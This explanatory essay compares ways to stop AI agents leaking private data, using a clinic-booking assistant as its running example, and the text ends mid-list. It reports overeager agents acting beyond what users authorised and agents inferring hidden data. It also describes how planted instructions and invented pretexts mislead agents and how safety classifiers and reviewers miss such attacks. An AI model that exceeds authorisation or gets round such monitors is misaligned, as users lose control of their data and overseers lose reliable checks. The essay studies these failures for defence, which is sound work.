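Suppose the assistant answers the clinic by filling in a form from the user's profile, and includes everything the clinic asked for. The type of each item is certain because the profile names its fields. The program allows the name, date of birth, phone number and allergies, masks the employer, and blocks the message because it includes the psychiatric history. The assistant removes the psychiatric history and resends the form, and the booking goes through.

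The same table works much worse if the assistant writes a free-text email: "Anna Keller, born 12 March 1988, 212-555-5555. Allergic to penicillin. I work at Hartwell Foods and had treatment for depression in 2019. Thursday at ten is fine." Presidio can mark the name and the phone number. It gives the birth date, the year of treatment and the appointment time the same type, "date or time", so its labels don't show which date is the birthday. Its published list has no type for an employer. An engineer can turn on the tagger's organisation label, but that would also mark the clinic's name unless that name is on the allow list.

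The list has no type for an allergy or a health condition either. Presidio may leave both the penicillin and the depression unmarked, and the program then has no type to look up in the table. If the program lets unmarked text through, the clinic learns about the depression. Blocking all unmarked text would stop nearly every sentence the assistant writes. A deny list of medical terms would help with this email but not with one that describes the illness in other words. The approach suits messages built from typed fields better than prose, and a recogniser misses some items even of the types it covers.

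### What the defenders gain

Neither a pattern nor a tagger can follow an injected instruction. A false but plausible reason for sharing data has no effect on the table either, because the table takes only the data type and the recipient as inputs. An attacker can still try to get data written in a form that the recogniser misses.

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured what outside enforcement adds when the model already has rules in its prompt. Their program sits between the agent and a company's data, and it denies each call, holds it for an outside decision or permits it. The program can narrow a permitted query before the query runs, then remove records and fields from the results and mask text that matches a pattern. The data's owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and the agent's builder can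 only tighten those limits. The researchers work for the software company Redpanda, which runs a fuller version of the system in production.

The researchers ran 71 tasks on imitations of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow, with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer or if a forbidden change went through. Six data-handling rules in the prompt reduced exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7% of trials. Protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without those rules. Adding the outside program reduced the overall failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. When each family of similar tasks was given equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

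On 20 of the tasks, another model played the attacker and could rephrase its request after each reply. It caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs against the prompt rules and in 0.9% against the outside program. The attacker didn't have access to the policy, so one that did might cause more failures.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the other controls together protected 88.6% of trials. Adding the ordinary pattern matching described above raised this to 100% by masking passwords and similar secrets in text that the agent needed to read. Masking couldn't stop the agent from inferring hidden data. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full system, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format.

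Much of the program's advantage came from checking data before the agent saw it. Millstone and colleagues also tested a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a reviewer of the agent's messages, and trials with it failed 58.6% of the time. But the reviewer saw only what the agent wrote after its tools had run, by which time protected data had often already reached the agent. They didn't test a language model at the earlier point, where the rules operated. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for checking data before the agent sees it, but weaker evidence for using rules to do so.

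Agents also completed fewer tasks with the outside program. According to one of the models that judged the results, they did the requested job in 60.9% of trials, compared with 79.1% with prompt rules alone. Some of that drop was intended, because the policy denied or held the requested operation in 12 of the 71 tasks. On the 54 tasks where the policy only trimmed the data, agents still finished 71.7% of trials.

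### Replay, testing and speed

Presidio can help explain why a record went to the wrong recipient by reporting which pattern matched, the original score, the context word that raised it and the final score. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) extends this kind of explanation to the whole decision. Its system compares each proposed action with written rules and returns "deny", "review" or "allow". A matching "deny" rule always overrides other matches, and an action that matches no rule goes to a person. The system records the rules that matched, the evidence and the version of the policy, so an auditor can rerun an old request under the policy in force at the time and get the same answer.

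The log is hard to alter unnoticed. Each record gets a digital fingerprint, which the system computes from the record together with the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the new record, ∥ joins the two inputs and SHA256 is a standard function for making fingerprints. Changing an old record changes every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute them all, so the latest fingerprint needs a signature or a protected copy elsewhere.

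Tests of fixed rules also stay valid for longer. Before introducing a new policy, engineers can run it on a stored set of cases and list every decision that changes. AWS warns that an update from the supplier or an edit to the prompt can alter a language model's behaviour, so language models need more frequent testing. The neural tagger is a model too, but engineers can keep using the same version for years.

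A language model's output may also vary when nobody has changed anything. AWS's *Agentic security* asserts, without giving measurements, that the same prompt can produce an acceptable response one time and a response that breaks policy the next. This usually happens because models choose each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes this randomness by making the model always choose the highest-scoring token.

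Even then, the output can vary, because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and all the text that follows may change.

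In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers matched.

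A classifier that returns one label stops long before the 102nd token, so it should vary much less than these answers did. The variation would mostly affect borderline cases, where two labels score almost the same. A company that runs its own model can remove the variation, but the model will run somewhat slower. Replaying a past decision is probably harder for a company that rents a model, because the supplier may change or withdraw it.

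Rules are also much faster. In *The effectiveness of personal data detection in LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Paracuellos, Such and colleagues timed Presidio and three small language models on 4,047 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. Presidio took about 0.12 seconds per message, and the models took 9 to 24 seconds. The models had to fill in a form with all the personal data they found, which takes longer than returning a label. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues asked only for a short structured decision, and the language model Gemma 4 31B took 1.34 seconds on average. Two widely used policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, took 1.89 and 8.56 milliseconds, although the setups differed too much for a strict comparison. A second's delay would matter for a search that checks thousands of old emails one by one, though hardly for one email to a clinic.

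### Where the table falls short

Somebody has to write the table before the clinic asks its question, and the table will contain that person's misjudgements. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' results show this. Their system was 98.9% accurate on 60,000 synthetic cases, but the answer key for those cases followed the same logic as the system. They then wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and had two people label them independently, and the two agreed on every scenario. Gemma matched their labels in 97.3% of the scenarios, while VeriWeave, Open Policy Agent and Cedar each matched them in 80%.

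None of the four wrongly allowed anything. All 30 of the rule systems' errors were cases sent for review that the two people would have allowed. The developers' provisional labels differed from the human labels in the same direction and in the same number of cases. The engines seem to have applied the policy correctly, and the policy was too cautious. Better rules might close the gap, as the researchers suggest, but someone would first have to identify which rules to change. The 150 cases tested judgement on stated facts, not resistance to manipulation, so Gemma's result doesn't answer the defenders' main objection to using a model.

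Rules also need data with declared types, and much data arrives without them. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of the tools on 100 popular servers that agents can connect to, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools declared the structure of what they return. For the rest, an engineer has to write a description of the output and keep it up to date.

The table above doesn't account for why the data is being shared. It lets a shop have the user's card number, which is right for a purchase but wrong for a survey. It also keeps her psychiatric history from every clinic, including one where she is seeking psychiatric treatment. An engineer could add a column for each purpose, but with 26 profile fields, ten kinds of recipient and ten purposes, the table would have 2,600 entries.

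Even a complete table couldn't establish what the purpose is. VeriWeave's rules can check the purpose included in a request, but the agent proposes the request. If the clinic's message has misled the agent about why the clinic wants a record, VeriWeave will apply its rules correctly to a false purpose. A program could instead take the purpose from the user's original instruction. "Book an appointment about a rash" is easy to classify, but a language model would probably have to interpret "sort out my health stuff".

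The people whose data is at stake usually can't write the rules. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers and 21 agent products available by April 2026. In 14 of the products, someone can write a policy that constrains the agent. Ordinary users mostly write plain-language instructions, which the agent's own model is supposed to read and obey, but an injected instruction can override them. The more reliable methods, in which a separate program or the operating system enforces the policy, generally require configuration files, code or an administrator's rights. Wang and colleagues conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default and have no easy way to get anything more reliable.

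There are a few exceptions, such as the list of forbidden commands in Claude Code and the permission settings in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, but both tools are for programmers. A language model could translate a user's wishes into formal rules for the user to check, as AWS already offers for its policy language. But in one system that Wang and colleagues cite, automatically written rules covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints, and a user who can't read the rules may not notice what is missing.

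### Blocking by default and asking the user

Defenders of rules reply that the table doesn't have to be complete. If the program blocks anything no rule permits and asks the user about it, a missing entry causes a delay rather than a leak. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested this default by removing the step that sends unknown actions for review. Wrongly allowed actions rose from none to 12.8% of their synthetic cases.

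The user can also supply information that the table lacks. She knows whether she is seeing the clinic about a rash or about her depression. If the clinic asks for her employer, the assistant can hold the message and ask her whether to include the employer's name. Millstone and colleagues require her answer to arrive through a channel that the agent can't read or forge, and a held call is denied if it expires without an answer. Their published tests cover holding a call but not resuming it after approval.

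The difficulty is that the program has to ask for approval often. In the 150 legal scenarios, the two human labellers wanted review in 20, while the rule systems would have asked for it in 50 and Gemma in 24. Fifteen of the 21 products in Wang and colleagues' survey ask for approval while the agent works, and a single programming task can trigger dozens of requests. That many requests would encourage users to click through them out of habit, as Willison warned. AWS acknowledges the problem and advises companies to require approval only for actions with serious consequences, such as sending sensitive information outside the company.

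Asking the user is probably manageable for a booking assistant with a short profile, since most clinics ask for the same few details and she can save her answers as new rules. An assistant that answers all her email would encounter new combinations of data, recipient and purpose every day, so she would have to either keep answering questions or save broad permissions that nobody reviews.

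## The case for letting a language model judge the content

A table of data types and recipients covers only the facts it has columns for. Supporters of language-model classifiers think other facts often decide whether sharing is proper, and that a program has to read the message to find them. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant about the weather near an oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The assistant sends the hospital's name and street address to a weather service, which needs only the city. An entity recogniser could label the name as an organisation, but the label doesn't show that the user probably has cancer. It would be proper to send the same name to the taxi firm that drives the user there.

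*Say Something Else* points out that users can't be expected to list every such detail beforehand. Suppose the booking assistant's user is about to leave her job and doesn't want anyone at work to know. A deny list would need every phrase that might reveal this, such as "my last day" or "once I've moved". An entity recogniser would need new training examples. She could instead add one sentence to a language-model classifier's instructions: "Don't let anyone at Hartwell Foods learn that I am leaving."

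OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models trained to label text under whatever written policy a developer supplies, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "bring-your-own-policy". Anyone can download them, and TechInformed reports that the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. A user could therefore run this model on a good desktop computer, without sending private data to another company for checking. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models may be too slow or costly to run on everything.

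### Rules and models on unfamiliar actions

*AgentTrust* (Yang, June 2026) compared rules with language models on commands that software agents might run. The classifier checks each command before it runs and returns "allow", "warn", "review" or "block". Yang uses the term "lexical threats" for dangerous commands that contain a telltale string, such as an instruction to delete a whole disk. Semantic threats look like harmless commands and differ from them only in destination, content or purpose. For example, uploading a file of stolen passwords to a company's approved storage looks like uploading a finished program there.

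The test set had 189 commands in eight categories, including database queries, cloud credentials and outgoing network traffic. Each category mixed harmless commands with malicious ones that looked similar. A second person relabelled the commands without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels largely matched (κ = 0.82, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect).

Yang also wrote the rules. The system's first version, described in an earlier paper also called *AgentTrust* (2026), had 170. To test whether the rules just needed more work, Yang studied similar examples and then added a set of rules for cloud systems.

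| Classifier | Correct verdicts | Harmless commands flagged | Dangerous commands let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules with the cloud set | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

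The added rules did not improve accuracy on database commands, which stayed at 29%, while Opus 4.8 reached 86%. They did raise accuracy from 52% to 65% on outgoing traffic and from 36% to 48% on software deployment, both of which Yang's table marks as semantic. The results therefore don't fully support Yang's conclusion that no amount of rule-writing can handle semantic threats. One person's rules are also weak evidence of what a team could write.

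On 630 more familiar commands, the original rules scored 95.4% and the best model on its own scored 91.0%. The rules had an advantage because *AgentTrust*'s developer had added some to fill gaps found with these commands, then kept the same commands in the test.

The 189-command test is adversarial in a limited sense because it includes malicious lookalikes, but nobody revised them to fool the models. The lookalikes are also mostly commands to computers, so the test provides little direct evidence on questions such as whether a clinic should learn who employs a patient.

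Yang notes that an agent reading a password to fix a program and one stealing the password can run identical commands. A language model can't tell the two apart either unless it also knows what the user asked for.

### What the classifier reads

Engineers therefore have to choose what information to give the model. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) gives its judge the five parts of an information flow defined by contextual integrity, along with a record of what the recipient has already received. For instance, a scheduling service may properly learn the time of a medical appointment, but that time could reveal an illness when combined with data the service already holds.

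Their system also looks ahead to every agent that will receive the item later in the task. In its stricter mode, it releases the item only if the judge accepts every step. The system's two modes reduced improper disclosures in a 144-case benchmark by 86% to 94% compared with a judge that knew the recipient's history but didn't look ahead. The agents kept about 94% to 96% of their accuracy on the task.

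The policy is ordinary text in the classifier's prompt. For the booking assistant, it might read: "Allow a detail only if this clinic needs it to arrange this appointment. A request from the clinic does not prove that the detail is needed. If you are unsure, answer 'ask the user'." The judge in *AgentTrust*'s first version checks for five risks, including data exposure and irreversible actions. Its prompt describes routine programming work as safe, to reduce false positives. The judge must answer in a fixed format, and the program treats an unreadable answer as "review".

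Models follow a clear policy better than they guess at an unstated one. Guo and colleagues gave the judge that scored their agents a list of protected details for each task. It agreed with human labels on 95.5% of 157 details (κ = 0.89). In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), four models instead had to decide for themselves whether an agent's message leaked something sensitive. On 60 messages, their average agreement with the researchers' labels was only κ = 0.45.

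Agreement rose to 0.54 when the models could read what members of the public had said about another reply to the same request. The majority view of those people reached 0.62, so the task is hard for humans too. Tamber and colleagues conclude that a single model can't yet judge such cases reliably. But their result suggests that a booking assistant could improve its classifier by showing it what the user decided about similar messages.

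Reusing saved verdicts can also cause errors. When Yang applied the verdict from the most similar past command without consulting the model again, that verdict was right only about 58% of the time on semantic cases. Showing the model past verdicts as examples worked better, provided they were reliable. Accuracy rose from 70% to 72% with the model's own verdicts, and to 84% when the system stored only verdicts on which two models agreed.

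### From an answer to a decision

A classifier can answer "Should this detail be blocked?" with one word. A program with access to the model's token scores can turn those for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

p(block) = e^(s_yes) / (e^(s_yes) + e^(s_no))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the result is about 0.73. The engineer chooses a threshold, and the program blocks anything above it. Suppose the classifier gives these results for a draft to the clinic:

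| Detail | Should the clinic get it? | p(block) |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Yes | 0.08 |
| Employer | No | 0.40 |
| Phone number | Yes | 0.45 |
| Psychiatric history | No | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent shares the employer's name. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 blocks the name but also blocks the phone number, which should be shared. No threshold gets both right, because the classifier scores the phone number higher than the name. The engineer would need a clearer policy, more context or a better model to fix that.

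The number also means different things for different models, so a threshold that works for one judge may work poorly for another. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compared 13 models with 677 people who rated how private various texts were, from 1 to 5. The models' ratings clustered around 3, whereas people chose 1 most often and each higher rating less often.

Yang's system asks the model to state its confidence. When the rules allow a familiar command, the model can override them only if its confidence is high enough. With Sonnet 4.6 in this role, the system let through 0.9% of dangerous commands, down from 6.1%, and still flagged 2.1% of harmless ones. The first version had no threshold and always took the more severe verdict, which raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0%. Yang had to set the threshold by hand for each provider's models.

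### A fast check and a slow one

The best-documented classifier of this kind in everyday use decides what Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may do without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users were approving 93% of permission requests, often without much attention. In auto mode, fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

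The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results that tools return, because planted instructions usually arrive there. Including both made the classifier perform worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses, but it blocked things users had plainly requested.

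Most of the prompt is the same for everyone. That part instructs the classifier to judge a command by its real effect and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. Users can change which systems are trusted, what is blocked and which exceptions are allowed.

The classifier then works in two stages. A fast check answers with one token and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it doesn't, a slower check reads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic reports these error rates:

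| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow check can only lift blocks, because it reviews only the actions the fast check blocked. For every 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts the number blocked from 850 to 40. For every 1,000 attempts to steal data, it lets through 39 that the fast check had caught, in addition to the 18 that the fast check missed.

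That trade-off makes sense for a programming agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. A booking assistant sends few emails, so an engineer might do better to skip the slow check and ask the user about everything the fast check flags.

The 17% figure is for overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. The booking assistant's classifier could similarly take "give the clinic whatever it needs" as permission to send the psychiatric history.

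OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its own programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little harm. The reviewer refused seven of the other 720. In testing, it missed 9.7% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's reviewer, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

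### Compared with asking the user

Defenders of rules want the program to ask the user whenever no rule applies, and Anthropic has since tested how well people review an agent's requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's requests while working on programming tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

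This is good evidence that frequent approval requests protect people poorly. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and a user might consider a single question about her own medical records more carefully. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

The company also improved the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, attacked it with synthetic cases. The main change was to give it more context, such as whether a destination for code is public or private. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

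### Rewriting a message instead of blocking it

All these classifiers label an action as a whole, whereas Li and Xu's system, ToolMinimize, changes the action's contents. In their example, it would replace the hospital's address with "New York, NY" and let the weather request go ahead.

Li and Xu first measured how often agents send unnecessary private data. Across 20 everyday tasks, 81% to 88% of three older models' tool calls contained some. Telling the models to minimise private data reduced that share to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model. Li and Xu therefore put a separate program between the agent and its tools.

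The program finds private details using patterns and lists, and then checks which fields the tool requires. It can delete a detail, make it less specific, replace it with a dummy value or shorten it. To measure the improvement, it gives each tool call a privacy cost:

cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × unnecessary)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4, and exposure is highest, at 1.0, for an outside company with no data agreement. The last term is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 if it does. In the weather request, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. If only the city is left in the request, the total is 0.

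This core system uses only rules and handles free text poorly. An email tool requires a message body, so the rules treat everything in the body as necessary. Li and Xu added an optional step in which GPT-4o judges whether the user's task needs each detail found. On 90 scenarios they had written themselves, the average reduction in privacy cost rose from 71.1% to 90.9%. For the 21 tool calls that were emails or chat messages, the reduction rose from zero to 100%. The extra step takes about 800 milliseconds, compared with under 2 for the rules.

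Those 100% figures probably overstate the model's performance, because GPT-4o seems to decide both which details the system removes and which ones count when the reduction is measured. On 307 tool calls from live models, where the rules already did well, the extra step raised the average reduction only from 88.9% to 91.6%.

GPT-4o also judges only the details that the earlier step finds. The patterns found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding an entity recogniser raised this to 73.9%. The system also rewrote two of 20 requests that needed no change. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. In the other four, all map requests, the rules had removed a necessary address. GPT-4o classified such addresses as essential, which supports using a model that reads the request.

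### When an attacker writes some of the text

The main objection is that the judge may read text written by someone who wants to mislead it. Li and Xu leave prompt injection out of their tests, but a booking assistant has to handle it. Suppose the clinic says it needs the user's psychiatric history because some treatments for rashes interact with antidepressants. That might be true, and a good judge should take it into account, but a dishonest recipient could write the same sentence.

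Supporters accept that their classifiers can fail. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says the reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving some commands. They write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

Supporters reply that an imperfect layer still makes an attack harder. Anthropic argues that the classifier in Claude Code "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". A separate scan looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads. An attacker has to get past that scan, take control of the agent and then make it attempt something the classifier will accept, even though the classifier never sees the planted text.

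A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives this some support. Planted instructions succeeded 19.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's reviewer switched on. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded with auto mode off, so the classifier had little left to prevent. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against either reviewer. An attacker who can keep revising a message until the judge accepts it may succeed considerably more often.

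A second layer adds more protection when it fails on different cases from the first. If an agent obeyed 5% of planted instructions and the classifier independently missed 5.7% of the resulting actions, about 0.3% of attacks would succeed. If the wording that fooled the agent also tended to fool the classifier, up to 5% could succeed. This is a reason to keep the attacker's words away from the classifier, as Anthropic does.

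Anthropic loses little by doing this because sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong whatever prompted it. The decision is harder for the booking assistant's classifier because whether the clinic should receive a detail may depend on its reason for asking, which is in the clinic's message. An engineer has to either let the classifier read the message or find a way to pass on the relevant facts without the clinic's wording.

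## The case for a language model that never reads the attacker's text

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues propose a middle position between written rules and a model that reads everything in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026). They agree with defenders of rules that planted text can mislead a model that judges an agent, just as it can mislead the agent. But they think some security decisions depend on what a request means, which written rules can't fully capture. They would use a model for those decisions and restrict both its input and what it may decide.

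Their paper, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and Johns Hopkins University, takes three positions. Agents that work in a changing environment often have to revise their plans and security policies. A trained model has to make some of the resulting security decisions, within strict limits. The system should ask the user when her wishes are ambiguous, because even a perfect model couldn't know which emails she considers "urgent". The paper supports these positions with worked examples and reports no experiments.

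### When a fixed plan stops working

CaMeL and similar designs protect an agent by fixing its plan before it reads anything from outside. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The plan calls a web address that the service has since replaced. An agent that can't change its plan will repeat the failed call. A more useful agent would find the new address in the service's documentation, but that would let outside text change the plan. A simple program can't easily tell whether the new address serves the task or adds a risky source of data.

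The plan could include a branch for this failure. Xiang and colleagues reply that nobody can list every possible error in advance, and that an attacker may be able to influence which branch the agent takes. The booking assistant could face the same problem if the clinic replied that another practice now handles rashes. The user would want the assistant to write to that practice, but a dishonest sender could also name a practice.

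Benchmarks rarely show this weakness. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. AgentDojo completion rates may therefore overstate how well fixed-plan agents would cope with less predictable work.

### Judging a change, or writing a check

Xiang and colleagues make two proposals for letting an agent adapt. In one, the agent's model must state which instructions it intends to follow, and a program traces each instruction to its source by matching the words. If an instruction came from outside, the system can block it or ask the user. It can also pass the proposed change to a judge, a language model that sees a structured record of the task but not the outside text. For the change of practice, the record might look like this:

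| Part of the record | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| User's task | Book a clinic appointment about a rash |
| Steps completed | Sent a booking request to the clinic |
| Proposed change | Send the request to a different practice |
| Source of the change | The clinic's reply |
| Data involved | Name, date of birth, phone number, allergies |

The judge never reads the sender's arguments for this change, but it can still use its language understanding to decide whether the change makes sense for someone with a rash.

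In the other proposal, a model writes a small program to check the response at a particular step. Xiang and colleagues' example is a request for a company's fourth-quarter revenue. The program takes the figure from the right cell of the right table, requires it to look like a number and ignores all other text on the page. For the booking, a model could write a check before the clinic replies. The check might accept only an appointment time and a list of profile fields. It would run the same way every time, and nothing the clinic wrote could make it accept more. But it might discard something useful, such as a warning that the clinic has moved.

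*Contextual Agent Security* (2025), an earlier paper, also has a model write rules that a program then enforces. The model writes a policy for each request, based on the user's words and on context that the developer has chosen to trust. If the user asks an agent to organise her files, for example, the policy might let it delete files only in the temporary folder.

Xiang and colleagues concede that security cannot be fully guaranteed when a model makes security decisions. They point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails. They aim to make crude attacks fail and successful ones require a lot of resources, and they want ordinary programs to make every decision that rules can handle.

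### AirGapAgent

AirGapAgent, which Google researchers published in 2024, applies this kind of restriction directly to the release decision. It uses two language models. The first, a minimiser, reads the user's task and stored data before the agent contacts anyone, and selects the fields the task needs. The second talks to the third party and has access only to those fields. If the third party asks for anything else, the request goes to the user, who can approve the release of that field.

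Bagdasarian and colleagues write the design as two functions. In slightly simplified notation:

U_min = M(t, U)

reply = A(q, t, U_min)

Here t is the task, U is the user's stored data, q is the third party's question, M is the minimiser and A is the conversational model. M and A both follow a general privacy instruction, such as to share only what the goal requires. An ordinary agent would instead compute A(q, t, U), with all of U available when it reads the question.

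The minimiser's inputs don't include q, so nothing the clinic writes can change U_min. For the booking, U_min would ideally contain the name, date of birth, phone number and allergies. A well-crafted message might still manipulate the conversational model, but that model can't reveal the user's psychiatric history because it never received it.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design against context hijacking, in which an attacker invents a pretext for a request. In one of their examples, the attacker claims that aliens are invading. For the main test, they had a language model write a pretext for each request. The attacker could ask only one question, and knew how the agent worked and which fields the profile had, but not what those fields contained.

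The full test combined 20 invented profiles, 26 fields and eight tasks, which makes 4,160 questions of each type. The main results come from an easier set of 2,400 questions. The agent chose between the correct value, two wrong values and a refusal. The privacy score is the share of private fields it kept from the attacker:

| Model | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attack | AirGapAgent, attack |
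|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

With Gemini Ultra, the attack reduced protection from 94% to 45% without the design, while protection with the design was 97%. However, the design also reduced the share of appropriate questions the agent answered correctly when there was no attack, from 98.9% to 88.7%. Gemini Ultra also produced the answer key, which the researchers inspected, so the other three models' results are probably a better guide to how the design would perform elsewhere.

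Harder conditions lowered the scores. On all 26 fields and eight tasks, AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra protected 93.2% of private fields under attack, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary agent. AirGapAgent scored 84.2% when it answered in its own words, although only refusals in the expected wording earned credit. The conversational model could also infer some withheld details, such as a name from an email address.

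The minimiser also needs a clear task. When the researchers gave it only a general area, such as "health care" or "recommendations", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6% even without an attack. Protection stayed at 100% for the doctor's appointment but fell to 50% for film recommendations. A user who says only "help me with this" would probably get much less protection.

### Later tests on newer models

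These results are now mainly of historical interest because all four models date from 2023 or early 2024. The closest later tests use different benchmarks and variations on the design, but they suggest the problem has persisted.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that negotiate with other companies' agents about travel, property and insurance. The other agent can adjust its requests over several messages, whereas AirGapAgent's attacker had only one. Attacks on private data succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-5 without protection and 10% of the time with two filters, called firewalls. With the filters, the assistant did its tasks about as well as without them, and sometimes better.

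One firewall from Abdelnabi and colleagues prepares the user's data before the assistant receives it, much as AirGapAgent's minimiser does, and never reads the other agent's messages. They object that AirGapAgent can only share or withhold an item. Their firewall can also make an item less specific, using rules a model has drawn from earlier conversations. For example, it changes a home address to "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age to "adult".

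*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested more recent models on 265 workplace scenarios without an attacker. Given all the data and a strongly worded privacy instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol still passed on 24.8% of the inappropriate details at least once in three runs. Each of two filters inspired by AirGapAgent reduced this to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts that the system gathered fell from 97.0% to 74.6% with one filter and 77.9% with the other. This loss is larger than AirGapAgent's ten points, though these filters clean up a model's output, whereas AirGapAgent selects data before contact with a third party.

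The leaks that remained without a filter also support making items less specific. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to something the task needed. A colleague arranging a meeting might need to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that she is seeing a doctor. A minimiser that can only keep or drop the whole calendar entry will either reveal the doctor's appointment or withhold the time.

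### Scoring each item on the screen

An agent may also release private data to the company that runs its model. Many agents that operate a computer send a remote server a description of everything on the screen, including open messages and notifications unrelated to the task. The description is often an accessibility tree, the structured list of text, buttons and input fields that an operating system provides for screen readers.

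Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, use a specialised model on the user's own device to trim this list before it leaves. The model gives each element two scores from 0 to 10. The sensitivity score reflects how risky the element is to disclose, and the necessity score reflects how much the current task needs it. A fixed rule then decides what to do:

- If necessity is below 1, remove the element.
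- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, replace the content with a placeholder.
- Otherwise, keep the element.

With invented scores, the screen during a clinic booking might produce these results:

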